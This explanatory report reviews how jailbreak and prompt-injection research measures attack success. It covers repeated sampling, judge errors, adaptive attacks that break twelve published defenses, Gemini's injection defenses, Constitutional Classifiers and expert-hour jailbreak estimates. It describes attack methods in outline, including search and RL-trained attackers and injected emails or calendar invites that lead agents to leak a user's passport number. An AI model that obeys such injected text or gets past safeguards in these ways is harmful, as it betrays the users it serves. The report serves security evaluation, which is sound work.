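One of the researchers also read answers and, without a formal standard, estimated the rate at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues also used the classifier from Huang's paper. If it overcounted successes as much in their test, the 83% is well above the share of requests that got a useful harmful answer. Their high sampling temperature may have widened this gap by producing more incoherent text.

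Plain repetition still does surprisingly well with a stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues also tested eight jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B. By the third judge's scoring, the best of these succeeded on 30% of the requests, while repeating the plain request succeeded on 50%. However, repetition had 100 tries, while no jailbreak had more than 25 and some had only one.

Beating a single plain request is therefore very weak evidence that a jailbreak is effective. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone presenting a new jailbreak to show that it beats a plain request repeated the same number of times. Some claims about sophisticated attacks would probably fail this test, but not all. A jailbreak that works on the first try is more dangerous than one that needs 50 tries if the company suspends accounts after a few refused requests. Both re-tests used a small model from 2023, so they don't show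 how often repetition works on current products.

For a company, the same results mean one refusal is weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They call this a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

### Different ways to count

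Researchers can report very different success rates from the same answers. Suppose a test has 100 requests. Ten succeed on every try, 40 succeed on 5% of tries, and 50 never succeed. With independent tries, the expected results are:

| Counting rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One try per request | 12% |
| At least one success in 50 tries | 47% |
| Success on all 50 tries | 10% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the first two rules and gives each request its own unknown chance of success, so it doesn't treat the average as if it applied to every request. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the third rule to measure how reliably an attack works. With more attempts, the success rate can only rise under the second rule and only fall under the third. The second rule is right for an attacker who needs a single answer and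 can recognize a good one, while the third suits someone who wants a jailbreak that works every time, perhaps to sell it.

Researchers also choose whether the attacker may use a different jailbreak for each request. If ten jailbreaks each work on a different tenth of the requests, an attacker who can try all ten on every request always succeeds, while one who has to use the same jailbreak throughout succeeds 10% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues report that different papers have called both rates "Top-1". They also found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so readers often can't tell which rule the researchers used.

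Changing the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed one method up to 25 answers per request and another only one, the first had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they allowed both up to five, the second led by 66% to 16%. But they had also cut the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

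### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose an attack really succeeds on a share a of requests. An automatic judge correctly accepts a share t of these successes, which adds t × a to the reported rate. The other requests, a share of 1 − a, really fail, but the judge wrongly accepts a share f of them. With one try per request, the expected result is

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks really succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. It makes different kinds of mistakes, however. The scores they give correspond to these error rates:

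- System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%
- System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

A reader would conclude that system A is safer, and knowing that the judge was equally accurate on both would only make the mistake more convincing. A researcher who knows t and f for each system can recover the true rate:

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. But jailbreak papers rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model, and the errors can also differ between attacks.

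Real judges have produced similar reversals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of one jailbreak on two Claude models. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that involved translation ranked first of eight with the keyword judge, at 96.0%, and last with the language model judge, at 2.7%. They read 50 of the attack's answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal, so the keyword judge, which checked only for refusals, counted them as successes.

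Allowing more attempts makes a judge's false positives more damaging, because a single one is enough to count the whole request as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes would report a success rate of about 39.5% after 50 attempts, even if every answer was harmless. With a 4% error rate, the reported success rate would be about 87%. Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. If a model refuses in nearly the same words every time, the judge will probably make the same decision every time, and the success rate will be much less inflated.

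Estimates of how often judges err vary widely. Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 answers by hand and found that the judge from HarmBench, a popular jailbreak benchmark, was right 92% of the time. It wrongly accepted 4% of failures and missed 18% of successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges, including the one from HarmBench, did only slightly better than chance.

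The choice of answers probably explains much of this gap. In the second study, people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the result understates how accurate judges are overall. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers the flagging judge missed.

A success rate depends on which answers the automatic judge flags as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The 96.0% that He and colleagues measured for Best-of-N also came from an automatic judge, so its lead over TAP at 100 calls may partly reflect false alarms.

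Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, since in some cases nearly all agreed on the wrong answer. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, a request has a 22% chance of being a real success with one flagged answer and a 92% chance with ten.

### Test requests that broke no policy

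Even a perfect judge would give a misleading result if the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. In some categories, such as adult content, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

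They compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several requests asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without naming a candidate or an issue, so a model could say yes without producing any. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Because so few of the requests were clear violations, that figure is weak evidence of whether the ban was working.

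All six members of Chouldechova's team worked at Microsoft, which sells AI products and has an interest in lower reported jailbreak success rates. But their assessment is easy to check because they published all ten requests with their reasons. A stricter reader might count some of the borderline cases as violations.

Success rates are also hard to compare between categories when the requests differ in severity. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model will answer more of the mild ones even if it handles both subjects equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues found no accepted method for making requests in different categories equally difficult. They suggest using harmful requests from real users, so that a higher rate in one category would at least show where the model gives harmful answers more often in practice.

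The harmless requests also affect the comparison between plain repetition and the best jailbreak, since both used the same 160 requests. A model has no reason to refuse a question about dating apps, so such questions raise the success rate of any method. With 50 tries, nearly all of these questions will succeed with or without a jailbreak, which makes the two methods look more alike than they would on requests that a model should refuse.

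## Prompt injection defenses tested with fixed and with adaptive attacks

The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The attacker in a prompt injection is someone who wrote an email or web page that the user's AI agent reads. Many defenses that stopped fixed lists of injections have failed when attackers could revise each attempt.

### Why an agent that reads email is exposed

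An agent runs a model in a loop. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool, such as one that opens a calendar, and reads the result as text before deciding what to do next. A stranger's calendar invitation therefore reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, and current models don't reliably treat the request as an order and the invitation as information. If the invitation contains an instruction to send an email, the agent may follow it.

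*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's input. The solution depends on SQL having a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

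The risk also depends on the user's request. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, a small agent never carried out the attacker's instructions while doing office tasks such as summarizing appointments, but did so 58.3% of the time on a messaging platform, where its own tasks involved taking actions.

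### How a static test works

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. It combines them with attacker goals to make 629 test cases. The tester puts a prewritten instruction into something the agent will read during its task, and a program then checks whether the attacker's action took place. This avoids much of the trouble that jailbreak researchers have with judges, because the program can directly verify actions such as a payment to the attacker's account.

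In a fixed attack, the injected instruction is worded the same way for every defense. A detector can therefore pass the test by recognizing that wording and still miss a differently worded instruction with the same aim.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The largest re-test is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published in October 2025. They attacked twelve defenses of four types:

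- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text computed to discourage harmful answers.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Detectors:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to screen text.
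- **Hidden checks:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defenses against jailbreaks. The others deal mainly with prompt injection.

One attack used reinforcement learning to train a language model on the scores of its attempts against a defense. It targeted RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. A gradient-based attack also targeted RPO. The other eight defenses were tested with a search program, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts, and in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

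MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search program reached 96%. The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

For the defenses that can be added to any model, Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's own fixed attack, which allows a comparison on the same models:

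| Defense | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
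| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard was the least broken on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many of its ordinary tasks.

The fixed attack was enough to show that five of the seven defenses were weak on Gemini, where it succeeded between 15% and 28% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense. A developer who tested Spotlighting only on GPT-5 Mini with this attack could truthfully report zero successful attacks, and readers would credit Spotlighting even though the model resisted the attack without it.

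Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search program's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of this drop may be luck, since they ran the search only once per test case and the results vary a lot between runs.

The contestants and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of all contestants with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

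### What secrecy was worth

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the tool outputs probably caused them, rather than the user's request. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run can't design an injection to evade it.

Nasr and colleagues tested how much the defense MELON benefits when attackers don't know how it works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% when given the paper and implementation details. Letting the attacker revise its attempts added 53 percentage points, and explaining the defense added another 19.

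Keeping the defense secret stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would have worked if the attacker had known the defense. This benefit disappears once the attacker reads the paper. The figure also comes from one defense on one model, so secrecy may stop a larger or smaller share of attacks elsewhere.

Strictly speaking, the search that reached 76% was not adaptive. The contestants' attacks weren't adaptive either, because the organizers didn't tell them about the defenses. Informed contestants might have done even better.

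The attackers had information that someone emailing another person's agent would not have. Contestants saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search program received each detector's confidence score. An outside attacker could practice on their own copy of the product, but a commercial product probably wouldn't show them the detector's score.

### How much computing the attacks needed

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort that takes, so they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their figures still give some idea of the effort.

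The search program could make up to 800 tries per test case but rarely needed that many. When it succeeded, the median number of tries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense. On Gemini, it was 13 without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. If each try cost 10 cents, PIGuard would have raised the median cost of a successful attack from $1.30 to $4.60.

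These medians leave out the cases where the search failed. On GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the published median is 82 tries, but the search succeeded in only 49% of cases. Including the failures raises the median to more than 800.

The assumption of ample resources matters more for the four defenses tested against the trained attacker. For each test case, this attacker made 32 separate series of five tries, and the researchers then updated its weights. It started from a private model that had no safety training and that few outsiders could get. The near-total failure of Circuit Breakers and StruQ is therefore good evidence that they can be broken, but weaker evidence that an ordinary attacker would break them.

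Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with far fewer resources. Their program receives no information about which defense is in place, only how often an injection succeeds, and it has to find one text that works across several users' requests. On GPT-4o mini, it raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. Five defenses had kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero on that model, and the program exceeded that rate against all of them except Progent, which limits the agent's actions.

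*PIArena* (2026) also found that an attack that learns from feedback beat fixed attacks against nearly all defenses, and it calls the protection shown by static tests a false sense of security. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on a small model, attacks that learned from their results reached success rates of up to 50% against defenses that had looked strongest in static tests, including PIGuard and MELON.

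### Is it enough to stop unskilled attackers?

A defense that a skilled attacker can break may still stop everyone else. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks. The Gemini figures show how much it could matter. Suppose 1,000 injected emails reach Gemini agents, 990 of them copied from a known attack and 10 written with the search program. The expected number of successes is

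- without a defense: 0.30 × 990 + 1.00 × 10 = 307
- with Spotlighting: 0.28 × 990 + 0.99 × 10 ≈ 287
- with PIGuard: 0.00 × 990 + 0.71 × 10 ≈ 7

PIGuard would prevent nearly all the harm, if the company could accept an agent that fails most of its tasks. Spotlighting would prevent very little, so the argument doesn't hold for every broken defense. It also depends on attackers continuing to copy existing attacks. If all 1,000 used the search program, about 710 would get past PIGuard.

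The contest offers some direct evidence about attackers of mixed skill. In one scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. But on GPT-5 with low reasoning, 1.9% succeeded without a defense and 2.4% with MELON, so MELON didn't help there.

### Adapting, trying harder and trying again

An adaptive test often differs from a static one in several ways at once. The attacker may use a stronger search, pursue different goals or get more tries, and any of these can raise the success rate even if the attack isn't adapted to the defense.

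*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small models. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense, and succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defense. On the Llama 3 agent, ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defense, so optimizing the attack could have raised the success rate a great deal whether or not the defenses were effective.

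The study also included an optimized attack that ignored the defense, which is the better comparison for an adaptive attack. On the same agent, this attack succeeded 22% of the time against a filter for unusual text, while one adapted to the filter succeeded 61% of the time. Against a defense that rewrites incoming text, the rates were 8% and 54%. Adapting the attacks raised their success rates, as it had for image classifiers. The study used 100 test cases, judged only the agent's next one or two outputs, and didn't test combinations of defenses.

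The attacker's goals turned out to matter as much in Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*. The developers of StruQ and SecAlign, an earlier relative of MetaSecAlign, had tested mainly one injected request, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. They reported scores of 4% and 0% under a gradient-based attack. Jia and colleagues used requests from seven kinds of language task instead:

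| Defense | Score its developers reported | Same type of attack, varied requests | Attack adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 24% | 46% |

The scores measure how well the model performed the attacker's task, and the new ones come from only 50 test cases. For StruQ, most of the increase appeared before anyone adapted the attack.

Jia and colleagues list SecAlign, Attention Tracker, Instruction Hierarchy and a filter for unusual text as defenses that their developers did not test with adaptive attacks. Attention Tracker, a detector, caught every fixed attack on one benchmark but missed 96% of the adapted ones. Instruction Hierarchy, which trains a model to give some instructions priority over others, was already in use in GPT-4o mini. A known attack scored 68% against it, so an adaptive attack was hardly needed to show its weakness. PromptGuard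 caught every fixed attack on the benchmark used for Attention Tracker, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless texts.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, studied repeated attacks using a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML. Three recent models played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw how earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, depending on the defender, and in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests within 15 rounds. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

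The increase doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, which is close to the highest observed rate. A separate experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't won none of 36, although both had 15 tries.

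The scenarios may exaggerate the contrast between the first round and later ones, because Jain and colleagues revised them during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The defenders had no real tools, so a successful attack produced a forbidden output rather than an action. In another experiment, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds reduced attack success from 57.4% to 31.5%. A product that remembers repeated attempts could therefore do better than the main results suggest, if it can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker.

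### Rules outside the model

Some defenses assume that the model will sometimes obey an injected instruction, and limit what it can do when that happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that in CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model reads the untrusted content but can't change the program's steps. If the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, the program has no step for sending email, and a calendar entry can't add one. Progent instead checks every tool call against rules about which calls the task allows.

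Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios, so the failure of all twelve defenses they tested is not evidence against this approach. They added that such designs suit a limited set of tasks. For example, when a user asks an agent to do what an email says, the email has to influence the agent's actions.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with a small open model as the agent. Averaged over three types of software and three runs, Progent reduced the success of the standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

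Narisetty and colleagues tested a weak attack that used one handmade template, with no automated search or gradients, and did worse overall than the standard attack it was meant to improve on. An attacker who chose the better of the two for each type of software would have averaged 4.8%, still far below 25.8%. But they acknowledge that a result like this can come from a poor attack as easily as from a strong defense. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds its own agent security tools on the same principle.

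Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of user tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many language model calls. Some of the drop in successful attacks may have occurred because the agent completed fewer tasks of any kind, including attackers' tasks. But on the messaging platform, successful attacks fell by 81% while completed user tasks fell by 56%, so the agent's reduced usefulness doesn't explain the whole drop in attacks.

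Progent also held in the test by Ma and colleagues, where a more capable attacker rewrote its injections automatically but still didn't know it was facing Progent. Security instructions in the prompt, like rules outside the model, can greatly reduce the success of prewritten attacks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that work through a computer's command line and found that adding such instructions reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. The search program had broken other defenses that rely on the prompt, so a large drop against prewritten attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

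*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* supports a related defense, using a fixed rule to check the model's output before anyone sees it. The attacker, an AI system without access to the model's workings, sent messages directly to a chatbot to try to extract three secrets from its instructions. Five defenses that relied on added instructions or input screening failed after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attempts each. Two setups that blocked any response containing text from the secret instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts.

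That attacker was persistent, but the scoring favored the filter. The filter blocked exact matches with the secret text, and the scoring program counted only exact matches as leaks, so the chatbot could have given away a secret in encoded form without it being blocked or counted. The researchers acknowledge this gap in both the filter and the scoring. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The experiment also involved no agent, and checking for a few known secrets is much easier than deciding whether a payment is legitimate.

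Progent is harder to judge because a language model writes its rules and can loosen them in response to what the agent reads. An attacker might get that model to allow a harmful call. An attacker could also try to cause harm that the existing rules permit, such as getting an agent that is allowed to make payments to pay the wrong person. Narisetty and colleagues tried the first attack with their single template, and they name the second as the next to test, along with a gradient-based attack.

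## What AI companies assume about attackers when they test released models

Companies that release a model usually publish a system card describing how they tested its safety. Each test assumes a particular attacker, and a different attacker can reverse the result. In 2025, Google DeepMind found that only 18% of a fixed set of prompt injections worked against Gemini 2.5. An attacker who could adapt to the model succeeded up to 94.6% of the time.

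### How Google tested Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants private information, such as a passport number, from a user's conversation with Gemini. The attacker can't see the conversation but can send the user an email or calendar invitation containing instructions for Gemini. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses one of its tools to send the number to the attacker. While preparing the message, the attacker may query the model thousands of times, and in some tests also sees the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The same message then has to work on hundreds of conversations the attacker has never seen.

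Several of these assumptions favor the attacker. Gemini always reads the malicious message, nobody limits or monitors the queries, and the tests leave out the extra protections in Google's products. But the attacker can send only one message, and someone who sent ten different ones might do better.

Against Gemini 2.0 without defenses, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario. Preparing a highly successful message cost less than $10.

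Shi and colleagues then added eight defenses to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. In the static test, they used messages prepared against the undefended model. Most of the defenses did poorly even in this test. A filter for unusual text, set to flag 1% of harmless messages, still let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time. In the adaptive test, they prepared new messages against each defended model, and these did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense.

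In the other eight, the old messages worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses made a good attack harder to find without making the model safer, as obfuscated gradients do in image classifiers. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive attacks would have overrated those defenses, so it makes sense to run both kinds and keep the result of the more successful attack.

Google's main defense was to train Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, paired with examples of the right response. This table shows how often adaptive attacks obtained a passport number before and after:

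| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and Actor-Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking text. The training nearly eliminated successful Beam Search attacks but hardly affected TAP in the calendar scenario, which used a tool that Google had kept out of the training examples.

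Shi and colleagues summarize the improvement as a reduction of about 47% across the three attacks, but this is a drop of 47 percentage points, from an average success rate of 89.4% to 42.1%. An attacker has reason to use the most successful attack available. If only the most successful attack in each scenario is counted, the average success rate fell by about 26 points, from 99.9% to 74.1%.

The improvement had looked much larger in the static test, where the success rate of attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 dropped from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts. These prompts covered more tools and kinds of data than the adaptive test, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%. Shi and colleagues still say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the static test. They all worked at Google DeepMind, which has little to gain from exaggerating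 how easily its own model fails.

An instruction in the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than the training. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% in the calendar scenario on Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% when combined with the training in Gemini 2.5. It would also interfere when a user wants Gemini to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues think it may work less well against multi-step attacks, and attacks in a later re-test broke other prompt-based defenses.

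"Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections" concludes that training a model against known attacks makes those attacks harder but does not make the model immune, and that products need further protection around the model. It also reports that newer versions of Gemini did not become more robust just by becoming more capable, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The evaluation used the same attack methods as the training, so it doesn't show how much the training helps against other methods.

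### One jailbreak for many questions

Anthropic assumes a different kind of attacker in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper about keeping its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate models that screen user prompts and Claude's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

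The attacker in this threat model has little scientific training and needs help throughout a long process. Finding a new jailbreak for every question would take a lot of work, so Anthropic tested for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to many forbidden questions.

In the first test, 183 people attacked an early version of the system over two months. They could send it messages and see the replies, but had no access to the weights. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours of work.

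An answer counted only if it was detailed enough. A language model compared it with a list of key points and assessed whether it was technically sound and offered concrete steps. This standard is much stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, which inflated success rates in many jailbreak papers. It also means that a finding of "no universal jailbreak" can be true even if there were many partial successes.

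The early version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic built a more permissive one and tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. In February 2025 it invited the public to try this version on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test, and four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

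The other participants' success is a problem for the focus on universal jailbreaks, because someone who wants eight answers doesn't care whether they come from one jailbreak or several. Needing several is harder and gives the company more chances to notice, but these participants managed it within a week.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours also doesn't rule out that a small team could find one within weeks. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of work, the result makes it about 95% certain that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, and five people working full-time put in 1,000 hours in five weeks. The testers averaged only about 16 hours each, and many may have tried the same ideas first, so their combined hours are weak evidence of what one determined team could do in several months.

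*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that is cheaper to run and refuses fewer harmless requests. Testers again had to find one jailbreak that worked on eight questions, and they reported their own hours. In about 1,700 hours, nobody got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a good result for a system that people can use, but it rests on fewer hours of testing than the 2025 public challenge needed to produce its one universal jailbreak.

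The claim leaves out many attackers. A chemist who is missing one step may need only one answer. The classifiers cover only particular subjects, so the result doesn't apply to fraud or harassment. Someone who steals the weights can also run Claude without the classifiers.

The strict definition of success also affects how companies judge jailbreaks reported after release. In 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. This assessment is consistent with the standard in Anthropic's tests. But the company was judging its own product, and an outside reviewer applying the same standard would be more convincing.

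### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization, measures how much expert effort it takes to jailbreak a model. For certain kinds of malicious requests, it found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, with the time to find a universal jailbreak rising from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

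The number of hours an attack takes can distinguish between models that all eventually fail, as can the counts of computing operations proposed for jailbreaks. That is useful because the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Hours also relate more directly to an attacker's budget than a percentage does.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead explained that companies had made their models robust for a subset of dangerous requests, while others still took about ten minutes. A model can therefore look very safe in its system card and produce toxic text on social media the same day. Times also varied between different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. The six hours needed to get hacking tips can't be compared with an earlier figure for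 biology to show whether safeguards are improving.

The hours spent finding a jailbreak probably overstate the difficulty for attackers who can copy it. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and a thousand people use it, the average is about 25 seconds per person. This is a good reason to look for universal jailbreaks, which are the ones most worth sharing. A company can limit the damage by finding and blocking a shared jailbreak quickly, but the hours it took to discover don't show how quickly the company will do that.

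The same hours may understate the difficulty for someone working alone. The institute's testers do this for a living, and a beginner might take much longer or give up. Testers working with the company's cooperation also don't have to worry that it will close their accounts, as it might after six hours of suspicious requests from an ordinary user. The measure would be more useful alongside results for less skilled people and the share of attempts that never succeeded.

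Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. According to The Star, testers at the AI Security Institute used a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused a dangerous request. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If a program carries out most of the attack, six hours of an expert's time may involve almost no computing or a great deal of it, which an attacker would have to pay for.

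Programs may now be better attackers than most people. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 on prompt injection scenarios from an earlier public contest. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by contrast, people collectively beat the search program. The two studies used different targets and programs, and OpenAI was describing its own tool, but testing that relies only on human testers is becoming weaker.

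According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6, the equivalent of one chip running for 80 years. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, this would cost about $1 million. Few criminals would spend that much, although a government could. One attack found this way succeeded 10.0% of the time before OpenAI added further protections and never afterwards. This shows that OpenAI blocked one known attack, but a new search might find others.

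### With and without the product's safeguards

Companies and outside testers often test models with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. The products would be harder to jailbreak than the model tested.

One of the tests used a fixed set of requests that attacker programs had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more of them than its predecessors did. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected because the requests were designed to beat them. For the same reason, the comparison exaggerates Astra's progress. Half the requests came from an attacker program that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which guards against Astra having learned only one attacker's patterns, but the comparison is still biased against the older models.

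In a second, fairer test, attackers that OpenAI had also kept out of training conversed with the model and changed their approach in response to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any allowed attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

Testing a model with and without its classifiers can reveal problems that either test alone would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of whether OpenAI's next model would help people misuse biology. With all production safeguards on, the model refused requests about evading the screening of orders for genetic material throughout the assessment. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused these requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them even without the classifiers.

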